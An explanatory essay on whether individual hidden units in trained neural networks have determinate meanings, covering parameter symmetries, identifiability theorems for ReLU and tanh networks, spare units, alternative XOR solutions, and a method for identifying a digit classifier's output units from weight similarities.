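# Whether individual hidden units in trained neural networks have determinate meanings

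## What it means to ask what a unit stands for

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label for what the image shows. It passes numbers through layers of simple elements, which researchers call units or, by loose analogy with nerve cells, neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, finds the rule that links input to output by adjusting a large set of numbers inside the network until the outputs are correct on a collection of examples.

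People who want to know how a trained network works often name individual units, calling one a curve detector, for example, or another a unit for dogs' faces. Such a name is a claim about meaning, and what would make the claim true is less clear than it sounds. The difficulty lies partly in the word "meaning" and partly in the network, because training gives some units a meaning by design and assigns none to the rest.

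### A small digit classifier

A network that recognises handwritten digits is small enough to describe completely. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained many copies of one on MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Each copy began from a different random start. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 input units, each holding the brightness of one pixel. Two hidden layers of 50 units each follow, then an output layer of 10 units, one per digit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and to none in its own.

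Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, one unit's value affects the next. A unit multiplies every value that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used this scheme, which has changed little since. A common choice for f today is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function like this, the hidden layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

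Every hidden unit thus has two sets of weights. The incoming weights, together with the bias, determine which images activate the unit, and the outgoing weights determine how its activity affects the next layer. A unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights and 50 outgoing ones, while a unit in the second has 50 incoming and 10 outgoing. The whole network has 42,200 weights and 110 biases, and trained copies differ only in these values.

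The output units work a little differently. Their ten sums, z₀ to z₉, can take any value, and the usual last step in a classifier, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

Suppose that for some image the unit for 7 has the value 5, the unit for 9 has the value 3, and the other eight have 0. Softmax then gives about 84% for 7, 11% for 9 and roughly half a percent for each of the rest. Adding 100 to all ten values would not change these percentages, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so an output unit's value matters only relative to the other nine.

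### Where the labels stop

Training compares the probabilities with the label. For an image of a 7, the procedure works backwards from the output layer and changes each weight slightly, in whichever direction raises the probability of 7 and lowers the total for the other digits. It then repeats this with more images. Which output unit stands for 7 is a convention that the programmer sets before training. If the programmer had swapped 7 and 3 in the labels, the same unit would have come to stand for 3.

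After training, though, the convention is also a fact about the network, because that unit's value rises when the image shows a 7. A badly written 1 may raise it too. People would call that a mistake rather than conclude that the unit means "a 7 or a badly written 1", because the label supplies a standard by which the unit's value can be wrong.

Hidden units have no such standard. Rumelhart and colleagues describe them as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The learning procedure has to determine when they should be active, which, they write, amounts to "deciding what these units should represent". Earlier perceptrons also had elements between input and output, but engineers fixed the incoming connections by hand and so knew what each element detected. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams write in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a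 network with no hidden units has no internal representation, and the coding provided by the outside world has to suffice. In the digit network, that outside coding covers the input units, which stand for places in the image, and the output units, but not the 100 hidden units between them, whose meanings are in dispute.

Output units are also useful for testing methods that infer what a unit stands for from its weights, because their labels are known. A researcher can hide the labels, shuffle the ten output units, apply the method and count the correct answers. Lässig did this, and defined a representation's ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about what it stands for. Hidden units have no known labels to check against. Success on output units is some evidence that a method works, but they are a favourable case, because training pushed each one to track exactly one class and put no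 comparable pressure on hidden units to track a single thing.

### Three senses of "determinate"

Someone who calls a unit's meaning determinate may mean that one description covers the unit, because the same property of the input activates it every time. Such a unit is *single*. They may mean that an investigator could work out the description from the weights, without labels or help from whoever trained the network, in which case the meaning is *recoverable*. Or they may mean that training again from different random starting weights produces a unit with the same role, in which case the meaning is *repeatable*.

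The output unit for 7 has a single meaning because training gave it one, and that meaning is repeatable because every trained copy of the network has a unit for 7. Without its label, the unit is a row of 50 weights on hidden units that are also unlabeled, and we won't know whether its meaning is recoverable until somebody tries to recover it.

A hypothetical hidden unit might have incoming weights that make it active for either of two separate patterns, a horizontal bar near the top of the image or a closed loop near the bottom. Someone who studied the weights carefully could find both patterns and so recover the unit's behaviour, but the unit would not stand for a single thing unless "top bar or bottom loop" counts as one description. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

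A unit can also stand for one thing in one network without any unit doing so in an equivalent network. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of online research notes, gives the example of a network in which unit 37 might represent Nonna Anna's face, while other networks that compute exactly the same thing have no single unit that does. Finding the face in a single unit would then be luck, depending on the random numbers with which training began. This argument holds only if networks allow something like a rotation, a change of weights that mixes the units of a layer with one another without changing any output. The notes raise this possibility but do not prove it. Every such network does allow its units to be reordered (permutation symmetry), but reordering only moves the face from unit 37 to, say, unit 12, so a single unit still represents it.

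Which sense matters depends on the purpose. An engineer repairing one network needs only a unit whose meaning is single and recoverable, but someone reporting a loop detector as a finding about digit networks in general also needs the meaning to be repeatable.

### Response and use

Even for a single unit, we can ask both which inputs activate it and what effects its activity has. Neuroscientists face the same problem with nerve cells. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), sort the evidence under four terms: sensitive, specific, invariant and functional. The first three describe how a response r relates to a feature of interest s and to other features n. Their definitions use two quantities from information theory: entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information, I, which measures how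 much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

A response r is sensitive to a feature s if one can infer the feature from the response. I(s;r)/H(s) measures this as the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. The response is specific to the feature if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response, which I(s;r)/H(r) measures. It is invariant to other features n if they make no further difference to it when s is held fixed. The measure of invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where the bar means "given". All three measures run from 0 to 1.

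Sensitivity and specificity can easily differ, as an example from the digit network shows. Suppose that all ten digits are equally common, and that a hidden unit is on for every 1 and every 7 and off for everything else. If s is whether the image shows a 7, the unit's sensitivity is about 0.57 and its specificity about 0.37, because the unit is also on for every 1. If s is which of the ten digits the image shows, specificity rises to 1, because the digit determines whether the unit is on, but sensitivity drops to about 0.22, because knowing whether the unit is on leaves most of the uncertainty about the digit. If s is whether the image shows a 1 or a 7, both figures are 1. The unit is the same in all three cases, so a low score can result from how s is chosen.

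Real hidden units have graded values, which an investigator has to sort into bins before computing such figures. Pohl and colleagues warn that this binning introduces biases. But networks are easier to analyze than brains in one respect, because a trained network of this kind gives the same values for the same image every time. Noise and shifts of attention keep a nerve cell's specificity below 1, whereas in the network, any variation the chosen feature leaves unexplained must come from some other property of the image.

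That other property may be what drives the response. Pohl and colleagues use the example of a brain response to ripe apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, and only apples that can be both green and ripe will expose the error. The same error can occur with digits. Nearly every 8 has closed loops, so a loop detector will look like a detector of 8s unless researchers also test it on 0s, 6s and 9s.

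A response is functional as a representation of ripeness if later processes get their information about ripeness from it, for instance when a person decides whether to eat the apple. Pohl and colleagues treat this as a causal claim, which correlations cannot establish. A brain area may carry information about ripeness only because activity spills over into it, and play no part in the decision. Where possible, they want experimenters to change the response directly, while keeping the stimulus and task the same, and check whether behaviour changes.

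The digit network can contain an exact counterpart of the idle brain area. If a unit in the second hidden layer has ten equal outgoing weights, its activity adds the same amount to all ten output sums. Softmax cancels this addition, so the unit has no effect on the probabilities, however neatly it responds to loops. Conversely, a unit may sharply raise the probability of 7 while responding to a mixture of strokes that has no name.

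### Patterns over many units, or units one by one

The standard terms for how units might carry meaning come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local code, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland stress that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. Their example is a model of reading with a layer of letter units. That layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because a word activates several letter units and each letter occurs in many words. Similarly, the output layer of the digit network is local for digits, and a hidden layer that is distributed for digits might be local for strokes.

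The connectionists of the 1980s, who built models of the mind out of such networks, held that meaning lies in patterns of activity across units. They argued in part that such patterns use units economically. Hinton and colleagues imagined n units, each of which is active when a point falls inside its own zone of a k-dimensional space, and asked how accurately the units together locate the point. The set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone. Accuracy is therefore proportional to the number of edges that a line through the space crosses, which grows as n·rᵏ⁻¹ for zones of radius r. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 32. Larger zones give greater accuracy as long as the points to encode are sparse and the zones stay small compared with the space. But they also make units harder to interpret individually, because "each active unit is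 less specific in its meaning", they write, even though the combination is far more specific.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, asked what a unit's value means and rejected the obvious answer that each unit has the kind of meaning a word has. Units interact through very simple arithmetic. He argued that if complex thinking is to come out of such simple operations, the complexity has to be in the semantics, and the things with everyday meanings must be patterns over many units. On this view a single unit still has a meaning, but one more fine-grained than a word's. For example, a model of English past tenses that he discusses uses features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990), in *Harmonic Grammar*, went further and held that a given unit has no semantic interpretation by itself. A hidden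 unit with a clear but fine-grained meaning would therefore count against the 1990 position but not the 1988 one.

The case for interpreting units one by one begins in the same literature. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees with identical structure, one English and one Italian. They called the code in its hidden units distributed, and then interpreted several units individually. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input has one unit per person and does not explicitly encode any of these properties. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the code is distributed for people but seems close to local for genealogical facts.

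In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made the stronger claim that the brain may devote single units to familiar words, faces and objects. Plaut and McClelland, who oppose him, quote his central distinction: what matters is whether a neuron *codes for* more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one. This is a reasonable defence against the common objection that units respond to several things. In the reading model, the unit for "blue" becomes partly active when the input is "blur", but it is still the unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland suggest that "codes for" must refer to the knowledge held in the connections. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, and removing that unit removes the word from the model.

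They reply first that nobody can establish that a unit responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. A strong response to one face in a small set may be a response to some detail that many untested faces share. Their second reply is that "one thing" needs a definition, and they find that Bowers never gives one. This reply seems the more damaging, since better testing would not answer it.

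Plaut and McClelland allow that single units may be interpretable. They think the learning procedure and the task affect how many units are active at once and how closely the things each unit responds to are related. Tasks in which similar inputs require similar outputs tend to produce dense activity, while tasks with more arbitrary pairings, such as recognising faces, tend to produce sparse activity. They care less about whether single units are interpretable than about whether whole patterns of activity are similar to one another in the right ways.

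## Which changes to the weights leave the computation unchanged

Two networks with different weights are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A symmetry is a rule for changing a network's weights that always produces an equivalent network. Anyone who interprets a hidden unit needs to know the symmetries, because a property that a symmetry can change depends on the particular set of weights and gives no information about what the network computes. Ordinary networks have few kinds of symmetry, and these leave the role of a hidden unit more secure than the example of Nonna Anna's face suggested.

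### Reordering the hidden units

Write W₁ for the table of a hidden layer's incoming weights, with one row for each unit, and W₂ for its outgoing weights, with one column for each unit. Leaving the biases aside, the layer passes W₂σ(W₁x) to the next one, where x is the input and σ is the nonlinear function. Now take a permutation matrix P, which puts the entries of a list into a new order, and its transpose Pᵀ, which puts them back. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way changes nothing:

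W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step holds because σ is the same function for every unit, so reordering the sums before or after applying it gives the same result. The second step holds because Pᵀ undoes P, and the permutation reorders the biases along with their units.

A layer of 50 units has 50! possible orders, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. The digit network has two such layers, whose orders can vary independently, so every trained copy has 50! × 50!, or roughly 10¹²⁹, versions that classify all images identically. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* mentions two papers from the 1990s that describe a benefit of having so many versions. The large number of equally good weight settings makes it less surprising that training from different random starts produces networks that behave almost alike.

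A unit's number is therefore arbitrary. Comparing unit 37 in two trained copies is like comparing two units drawn at random, so researchers must match up the units before comparing copies. But reordering the units moves each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, so permutation symmetry alone does not make a unit's role indeterminate.

### Scale, sign and a shift that softmax cancels

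ReLU has a second symmetry, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its values ten times larger but leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently, so the digit network has 100 free scale factors.

A ReLU unit that typically has the value 8 is therefore not necessarily more important than one that typically has the value 0.8. The size of a unit's outgoing weights doesn't indicate its importance either, unless one multiplies it by the size of the incoming weights. Scaling doesn't change which images turn the unit on, the ratio between its responses to any two images, or the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Most descriptions of units, such as "detects closed loops", depend only on these properties.

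A unit's final scale depends partly on its random initial weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, in an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the difference between the summed squares of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights never changes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gradually brings the two sums closer together.

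Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, instead of ReLU. Tanh levels off at both ends, so its units cannot be freely rescaled. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. It is therefore a matter of convention whether a tanh unit has the value 0.9 or −0.9 when the image contains a loop. A tanh version of the digit network would have 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns, about 10³⁰, in addition to the possible orderings of its units. ReLU does not allow this flip because it discards negative sums. For example, ReLU(3) is 3, but −ReLU(−3) is 0.

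The last of the common symmetries is in the output layer. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every output unit changes all ten sums by the same amount, v·h, where h is the list of values in the last hidden layer. Softmax cancels any amount that all the sums share, so the probabilities stay the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes this shift in its survey of known symmetries.

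Outgoing weights are easy to misread if one overlooks the shift. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of +2 to the output unit for 7 and +3 to each of the other nine. The unit's activity lowers the probability of 7, despite the positive weight, because it adds more to the input of every other output unit. Both the shift and the scaling of hidden units also change the angles between the output units' weight vectors, which complicates any method that compares those vectors.

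### Why a rotation usually fails

If a layer has no nonlinear function at all, the freedom is far greater. For any invertible matrix g,

(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the hidden units can exchange their contents in almost any proportion. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* takes this linear case as its starting point. If g is a rotation, even the overall size of the hidden activity stays the same. The notes compare this with factor analysis, in which statisticians explain many measurements by a few hidden factors and find that rotated factors explain the data equally well. If real networks had a similar freedom, the network with a unit for Nonna Anna's face would belong to a continuous family of equivalents, an idea that the author calls "a hunch, not a result".

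With ReLU, rotating the hidden units' sums before the activation and reversing the rotation afterward can change what the network computes. Suppose two units have sums of 3 and −1. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The next layer then receives −1 instead of 0 from the second unit.

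The same reasoning covers every way of mixing the units. Let M be a matrix that mixes the sums z. The next layer can compensate only if there is a matrix N with ReLU(Mz) = N·ReLU(z) for every z. Each entry on the left has a kink where one of the mixed sums is zero. Kinks on the right can occur only where one of the original sums is zero, so each mixed sum must be a multiple of a single original sum. The multiple must also be positive, because a negative one would make the left side nonzero in some cases when all the original units are off. M can therefore only reorder and rescale the units.

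Deng and colleagues prove a stronger statement, which also allows the change to depend on the weights. They consider all maps from weights to weights that preserve the function of every network of a given shape and are smooth enough that their derivatives at any one point determine them everywhere. For ReLU networks with at least two units in every hidden layer, every such map consists of reordering and positive rescaling. The result also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, and residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output.

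So in a ReLU network with a unit that responds to Nonna Anna's face, one cannot simply rotate the representation of the face into a blend of units and keep the same computation. The unit may still exist by luck, because another training run might have learned a different function, but that is a separate question and needs its own evidence.

The rotation argument does hold wherever no unit-by-unit nonlinearity separates two sets of weights. Zhao and colleagues give an example from transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer's attention heads determine which positions in a text to draw on by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The comparison uses only their inner product, so multiplying the query weights by g⁻¹ and the key weights by gᵀ, for any invertible matrix g, doesn't change the result. A single entry of a query therefore need not play the same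 role in an equivalent network. The argument also holds for rotations in networks with radial activation functions, which scale a layer's whole vector of values by an amount that depends on the vector's length. One can tell from the architecture alone whether a given unit is open to this objection.

### Linear networks that draw an elephant

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the freedom to mix units in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. They derived formulas for all the weights that achieve the lowest possible error on a given set of training data. In one of their tasks, the input for each item is a random vector, and the target marks the categories above that item in a hierarchy.

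Low error places hardly any constraint on the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues picked optimal weights for a linear network such that the hidden activity of the items forms the outline of an elephant. The arrangement of the items in that layer does not reflect the structure of the task, even though the network solves it as well as any linear network can.

Researchers often compare hidden layers using a representational similarity matrix, in which each entry is the inner product of the hidden activity vectors for two inputs. The matrix ignores which unit is which, and rotating the hidden layer does not change it. In the elephant network, the matrix has a clear structure, but not that of the hierarchy. Among the optimal networks with the smallest total squared weights, the data determine a unique matrix, which reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Minimising hidden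 activity together with outgoing weights also gives a unique matrix, which follows the hierarchy.

Even in the most economical linear network, the hidden activity is unique only up to a rotation or reflection. This leaves a definite pattern of similarities but does not determine what any single unit does. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky's view that a given unit has no interpretation by itself is correct for this network. It does not carry over to ReLU networks, where rotation would change the function the network computes.

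Braun and colleagues also found that requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights pushes it towards a hidden layer that reflects its task. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or to perform well on new examples does not. They found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

### When the function fixes the weights

The converse question, called identifiability, is whether two networks of the same shape that compute the same function must be the same network up to reordering and rescaling. If so, the function determines each hidden unit's role, and any other network of that shape that computes the function has a unit with the same role. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives interpretation as one reason to study identifiability, since an interpretation of a layer is more meaningful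 if the weights it is based on are unique.

The first answers came in the 1990s, for networks with smooth activation functions. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights, up to reordering the hidden units and flipping signs, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag's 1993 paper on the subject is titled *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*. In 1994 Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, his result requires only a few conditions, which almost all weights satisfy, and the function then also determines the number of layers.

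A ReLU unit is harder to identify because it has no effect on the output while it is off, but the slope of the output can change where the unit switches on or off. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The slope changes only at the boundaries, where some unit's sum passes through zero. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. Its position gives the incoming weights and bias up to scale, and the change in slope across it shows what the unit contributes. The boundary of a second-layer unit bends where it crosses a first-layer boundary, and the bends give information about how the two units connect.

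Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use this geometry to identify the weights one layer at a time. They give a sufficient condition under which two ReLU networks that agree on some set of inputs must be the same up to reordering and rescaling, and so must agree on all other inputs. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording had earlier used the same idea to build a practical algorithm that approximately recovers a network's weights from its outputs. It requires each hidden unit's boundary to cross the boundaries of all units in the neighbouring layers.

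Other theorems establish which shapes of network can have identifiable weights. In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a version for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, including the digit network. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended the result to all shapes with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. They also showed that the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For the digit network, before softmax, that is 42,310 − 100 = 42,210. Rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden unit, and no other freedom applies everywhere.

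"Most" in that title refers to shapes of network, not to trained networks. For each of these shapes, Grillo and Montúfar prove that there is an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that any small enough change to weights in the set keeps them in the set. The theorem does not establish whether training ends inside such a set.

Some weights lie outside it. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, or if no input ever turns it on, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. Removing every superfluous unit makes the weights of Sussmann's networks unique, but this is not always true of deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of deep ReLU networks that have no removable units but still belong to continuous families of equivalent networks.

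A network with one hidden layer can illustrate a simpler failure. Consider the equation

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The equation holds for all inputs because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the two sides differ by x₁ + x₂ − x₁ − x₂, which is zero. Each side has three units, and two would not suffice, because the function has kinks along three different lines. Each unit on the left is on exactly where its counterpart on the right is off. The two networks therefore compute the same function, even though one has a unit for "x₁ is positive" and the other has a unit for "x₁ is negative". The function determines where each unit's boundary lies but not which side of it activates the unit. This example depends on an exact cancellation that trained weights would almost never satisfy, but the examples of Grillo and Montúfar do not need one.

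All these theorems also assume exact equality, which limits their practical use. Two trained digit classifiers might agree closely, but they would not compute exactly the same function, and close agreement implies much less about their weights. Nearly equal functions can require very different weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result that some sequences of networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer have functions that get ever closer to zero everywhere, while all weights that could produce those functions grow without limit.

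### Spare units

Training usually starts with more hidden units than the task requires. Suppose a unit detects loops and has an outgoing weight of +1 to the output unit for 8. Replacing it with two identical loop detectors whose outgoing weights to 8 are +5 and −4 leaves the output unchanged, because the two weights add up to +1. An investigator who examined only the copy with weight −4 would conclude that loops count as evidence against 8 in this network, although the two copies together make them evidence for 8. Switching that copy off would seem to confirm the mistake, because removing its negative contribution would raise the output sum for 8 on every image with a loop.

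Two copies of a unit can also cancel completely, as when their outgoing weights are +3 and −3. A single unit whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing either. Such units can respond to anything in the input without affecting the network's output.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, collected the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, including those that add or remove units. They use "feature" for the list of values that a unit takes over a set of inputs. They prove that, apart from reordering the units, all the symmetries they collected affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these changes.

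This result limits the problem that spare units pose. In a tanh network, every feature of the smallest equivalent network reappears, up to scale and sign, in all the larger ones that the symmetries can reach. In a ReLU network, every boundary that matters to the function keeps at least one unit, although the unit may face either way, as in the three-unit example. A role that the computation needs therefore cannot turn into a mixture, but it remains uncertain whether the unit under study has such a role or is a spare. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list accounts for all pairs of equivalent networks, and they leave aside symmetries that span several layers.

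Spare units are more damaging to comparisons of whole layers. Theiss and colleagues split the representational similarity matrix into a sum of contributions, one for each distinct feature, whether or not the function needs that feature. In a ReLU network, scaling can give each contribution any positive weight, so adding units widens the range of matrices the network can produce without changing its function. If no test input is a mixture of the others, the correlation between the network's matrix and any reference matrix can be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P inputs, P(P−1)/2 − 1 extra units are enough, which is 44 for ten images. A modest number of spare units could therefore make a classifier's hidden layer appear similar, by this measure, to almost anything, including a recording from a brain.

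#### What small weights rule out

These networks could exist, but training may be biased against them, for example because it favors small weights. Let a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias have length p and its outgoing weights length q. Rescaling the unit by α changes its total squared weight to α²p² + q²/α², which has a minimum of 2pq when the two terms are equal. This minimum is nine times as large for the pair of loop detectors with outgoing weights +5 and −4 as for the single detector they replaced. A feature that the function does not need also adds to the total squared weight unless all its weights are zero.

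Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can make the similarity table unique for any number of units. Each feature's share of the table then matches the size of its contribution to the function. The network may still contain copies of a unit, but they all push the output in the same direction, so interpreting one copy no longer misleads us about the others.

This holds only if the needed features can produce the whole function without extra features that only supply a linear term, and if the contributions of the different boundaries are linearly independent. The three-unit example violates the second condition, and its two versions have weights of the same size, so a preference for small weights does not favour either one. How much this helps in practice depends on how strongly training favoured small weights. There is less reason to assume that idle features have vanished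 in a network trained without weight decay.

### Two ways to compute XOR

Both identifiability and the minimum-weight result take the function as given, whereas training only supplies examples. The classic small task in which this matters is exclusive or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden ReLU units can solve it in more than one way. Network A uses the identity

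|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and network B computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Each network has two hidden units, neither of them redundant. The first four rows of the table cover the whole task, and the last two are inputs outside it.

| x₁, x₂ | A: ReLU(x₁−x₂) | A: ReLU(x₂−x₁) | Output of A | B: ReLU(x₁+x₂) | B: ReLU(x₁+x₂−1) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
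| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In network A, one unit responds when only the first input is on and the other when only the second is on. In network B, one unit counts the inputs that are on, and the other detects when both are on. Within each network, one can read these meanings off the weights, so they are single and recoverable in the terms of the first section. But finding a unit for "both inputs are on" in network B doesn't show that all XOR networks contain one, since network A does not. The two networks compute different functions that agree on the four XOR inputs. As the last two rows show, no symmetry connects them, so they are not an exception to the identifiability theorems.

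Training can produce both network A and network B. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR from random starts, with the inputs written as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. They analyzed only the 296 that had reached a loss below 10⁻¹² after ten million steps. When differences of order and scale are ignored, these networks fall into six groups. Apart from scale and a constant added to the output, network A corresponds to a group of 83 and network B to a group of 34. The six groups form two families, of 140 and 156 networks, according to the direction of the units' boundaries. Similarity tables from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues caution that other training methods might produce further solutions.

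Even full agreement over a realistic range of inputs does not always fix the units. A group of 32 networks in the same experiment corresponds to the formula

2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1) + 1

As long as both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the second sum is never negative, so its ReLU has no effect and the formula reduces to |x₁ − x₂|. It therefore matches network A everywhere in that range, including at fractions. But instead of a unit for "only the first input is on", this network has a unit that is active for every permitted input except one corner of the range, where its value is zero. The two functions differ only outside this range, for example at (2, 0), where network A gives 2 and this one gives 1. Pixel brightness also has a limited range, so two digit classifiers could agree on every image a scanner can produce and still contain units with different roles.

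Favouring small weights narrows the six solutions to two but does not decide between them. When all six give outputs of equal size on the four training inputs, the hidden layer's smallest total squared weight is 4 for two of them and about 7.5 for the other four. The two solutions with smaller weights were also the most frequent, accounting for 171 of the 296 networks. One is network A, whose units detect the two cases in which the inputs differ and raise the output. The other's units detect the two cases in which the inputs agree and lower the output. With inputs of −1 and +1, reversing the sign of one input and of the output turns either solution into the other and leaves the task unchanged. Their weights are therefore equally large, and only the random start determines which pair of detectors a training run produces.

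## Identifying an output unit's class from the weights alone

*Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, an early draft of Lässig's paper, starts from a puzzle about the brain. A file of zeros and ones is a picture of an apple only to someone with the right program to open it. A brain state has no such outside reader, yet it seems to be an experience of one thing rather than another. Lässig suggests that the relations among a network's parts might determine what each part represents, and he tests this on the shuffled output units of digit classifiers.

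### Ten rows of weights

Lässig trained 1,000 networks with ordinary backpropagation and another 1,000 with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of units at each training step. A further 1,000 networks kept their random starting weights as a control. Training lasted two epochs (passes through the training images). The two kinds of trained network classified digits about equally well.

Each output unit has a row of 50 incoming weights. Comparing rows from different networks entry by entry would not help, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Lässig therefore compared the rows within each network. For output units i and j with rows wᵢ and wⱼ, he computed the cosine similarity

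sᵢⱼ = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

which is 1 if the rows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One would expect the units for 4 and 9, which share several strokes, to draw on many of the same hidden units and so to have a fairly high similarity.

Reordering the hidden units leaves every similarity unchanged, because the dot product adds up the same 50 products in a different order. Lässig could therefore compare the similarity matrices of two networks without first matching up their hidden units. The matrix reduces 500 weights to 45 numbers, one for each pair of output units. Each number is a sum over the whole hidden layer, so the contribution of any single hidden unit is lost.

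### A match with three units

An example with three digits and invented numbers shows how similarities can identify units. Suppose that in networks with known labels, the average similarity is 0.6 between the units for 4 and 9, 0.3 between those for 7 and 9, and −0.1 between those for 4 and 7. A new network has three unlabelled output units, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.25 for A and B, −0.05 for A and C, and 0.55 for B and C. For each of the six ways to assign the digits to these units, the last column of the table gives the sum of the squared differences between the new network's similarities and the corresponding averages.

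| A | B | C | Reference value for A–B | Reference value for A–C | Reference value for B–C | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2475 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6075 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6675 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8475 |

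The best assignment makes A the 7, B the 9 and C the 4, and its error is 1/25 that of the next best. B must be the 9 because it is the only unit with a clearly positive similarity to both of the others, and C must be the 4 because it is more similar to B than A is.

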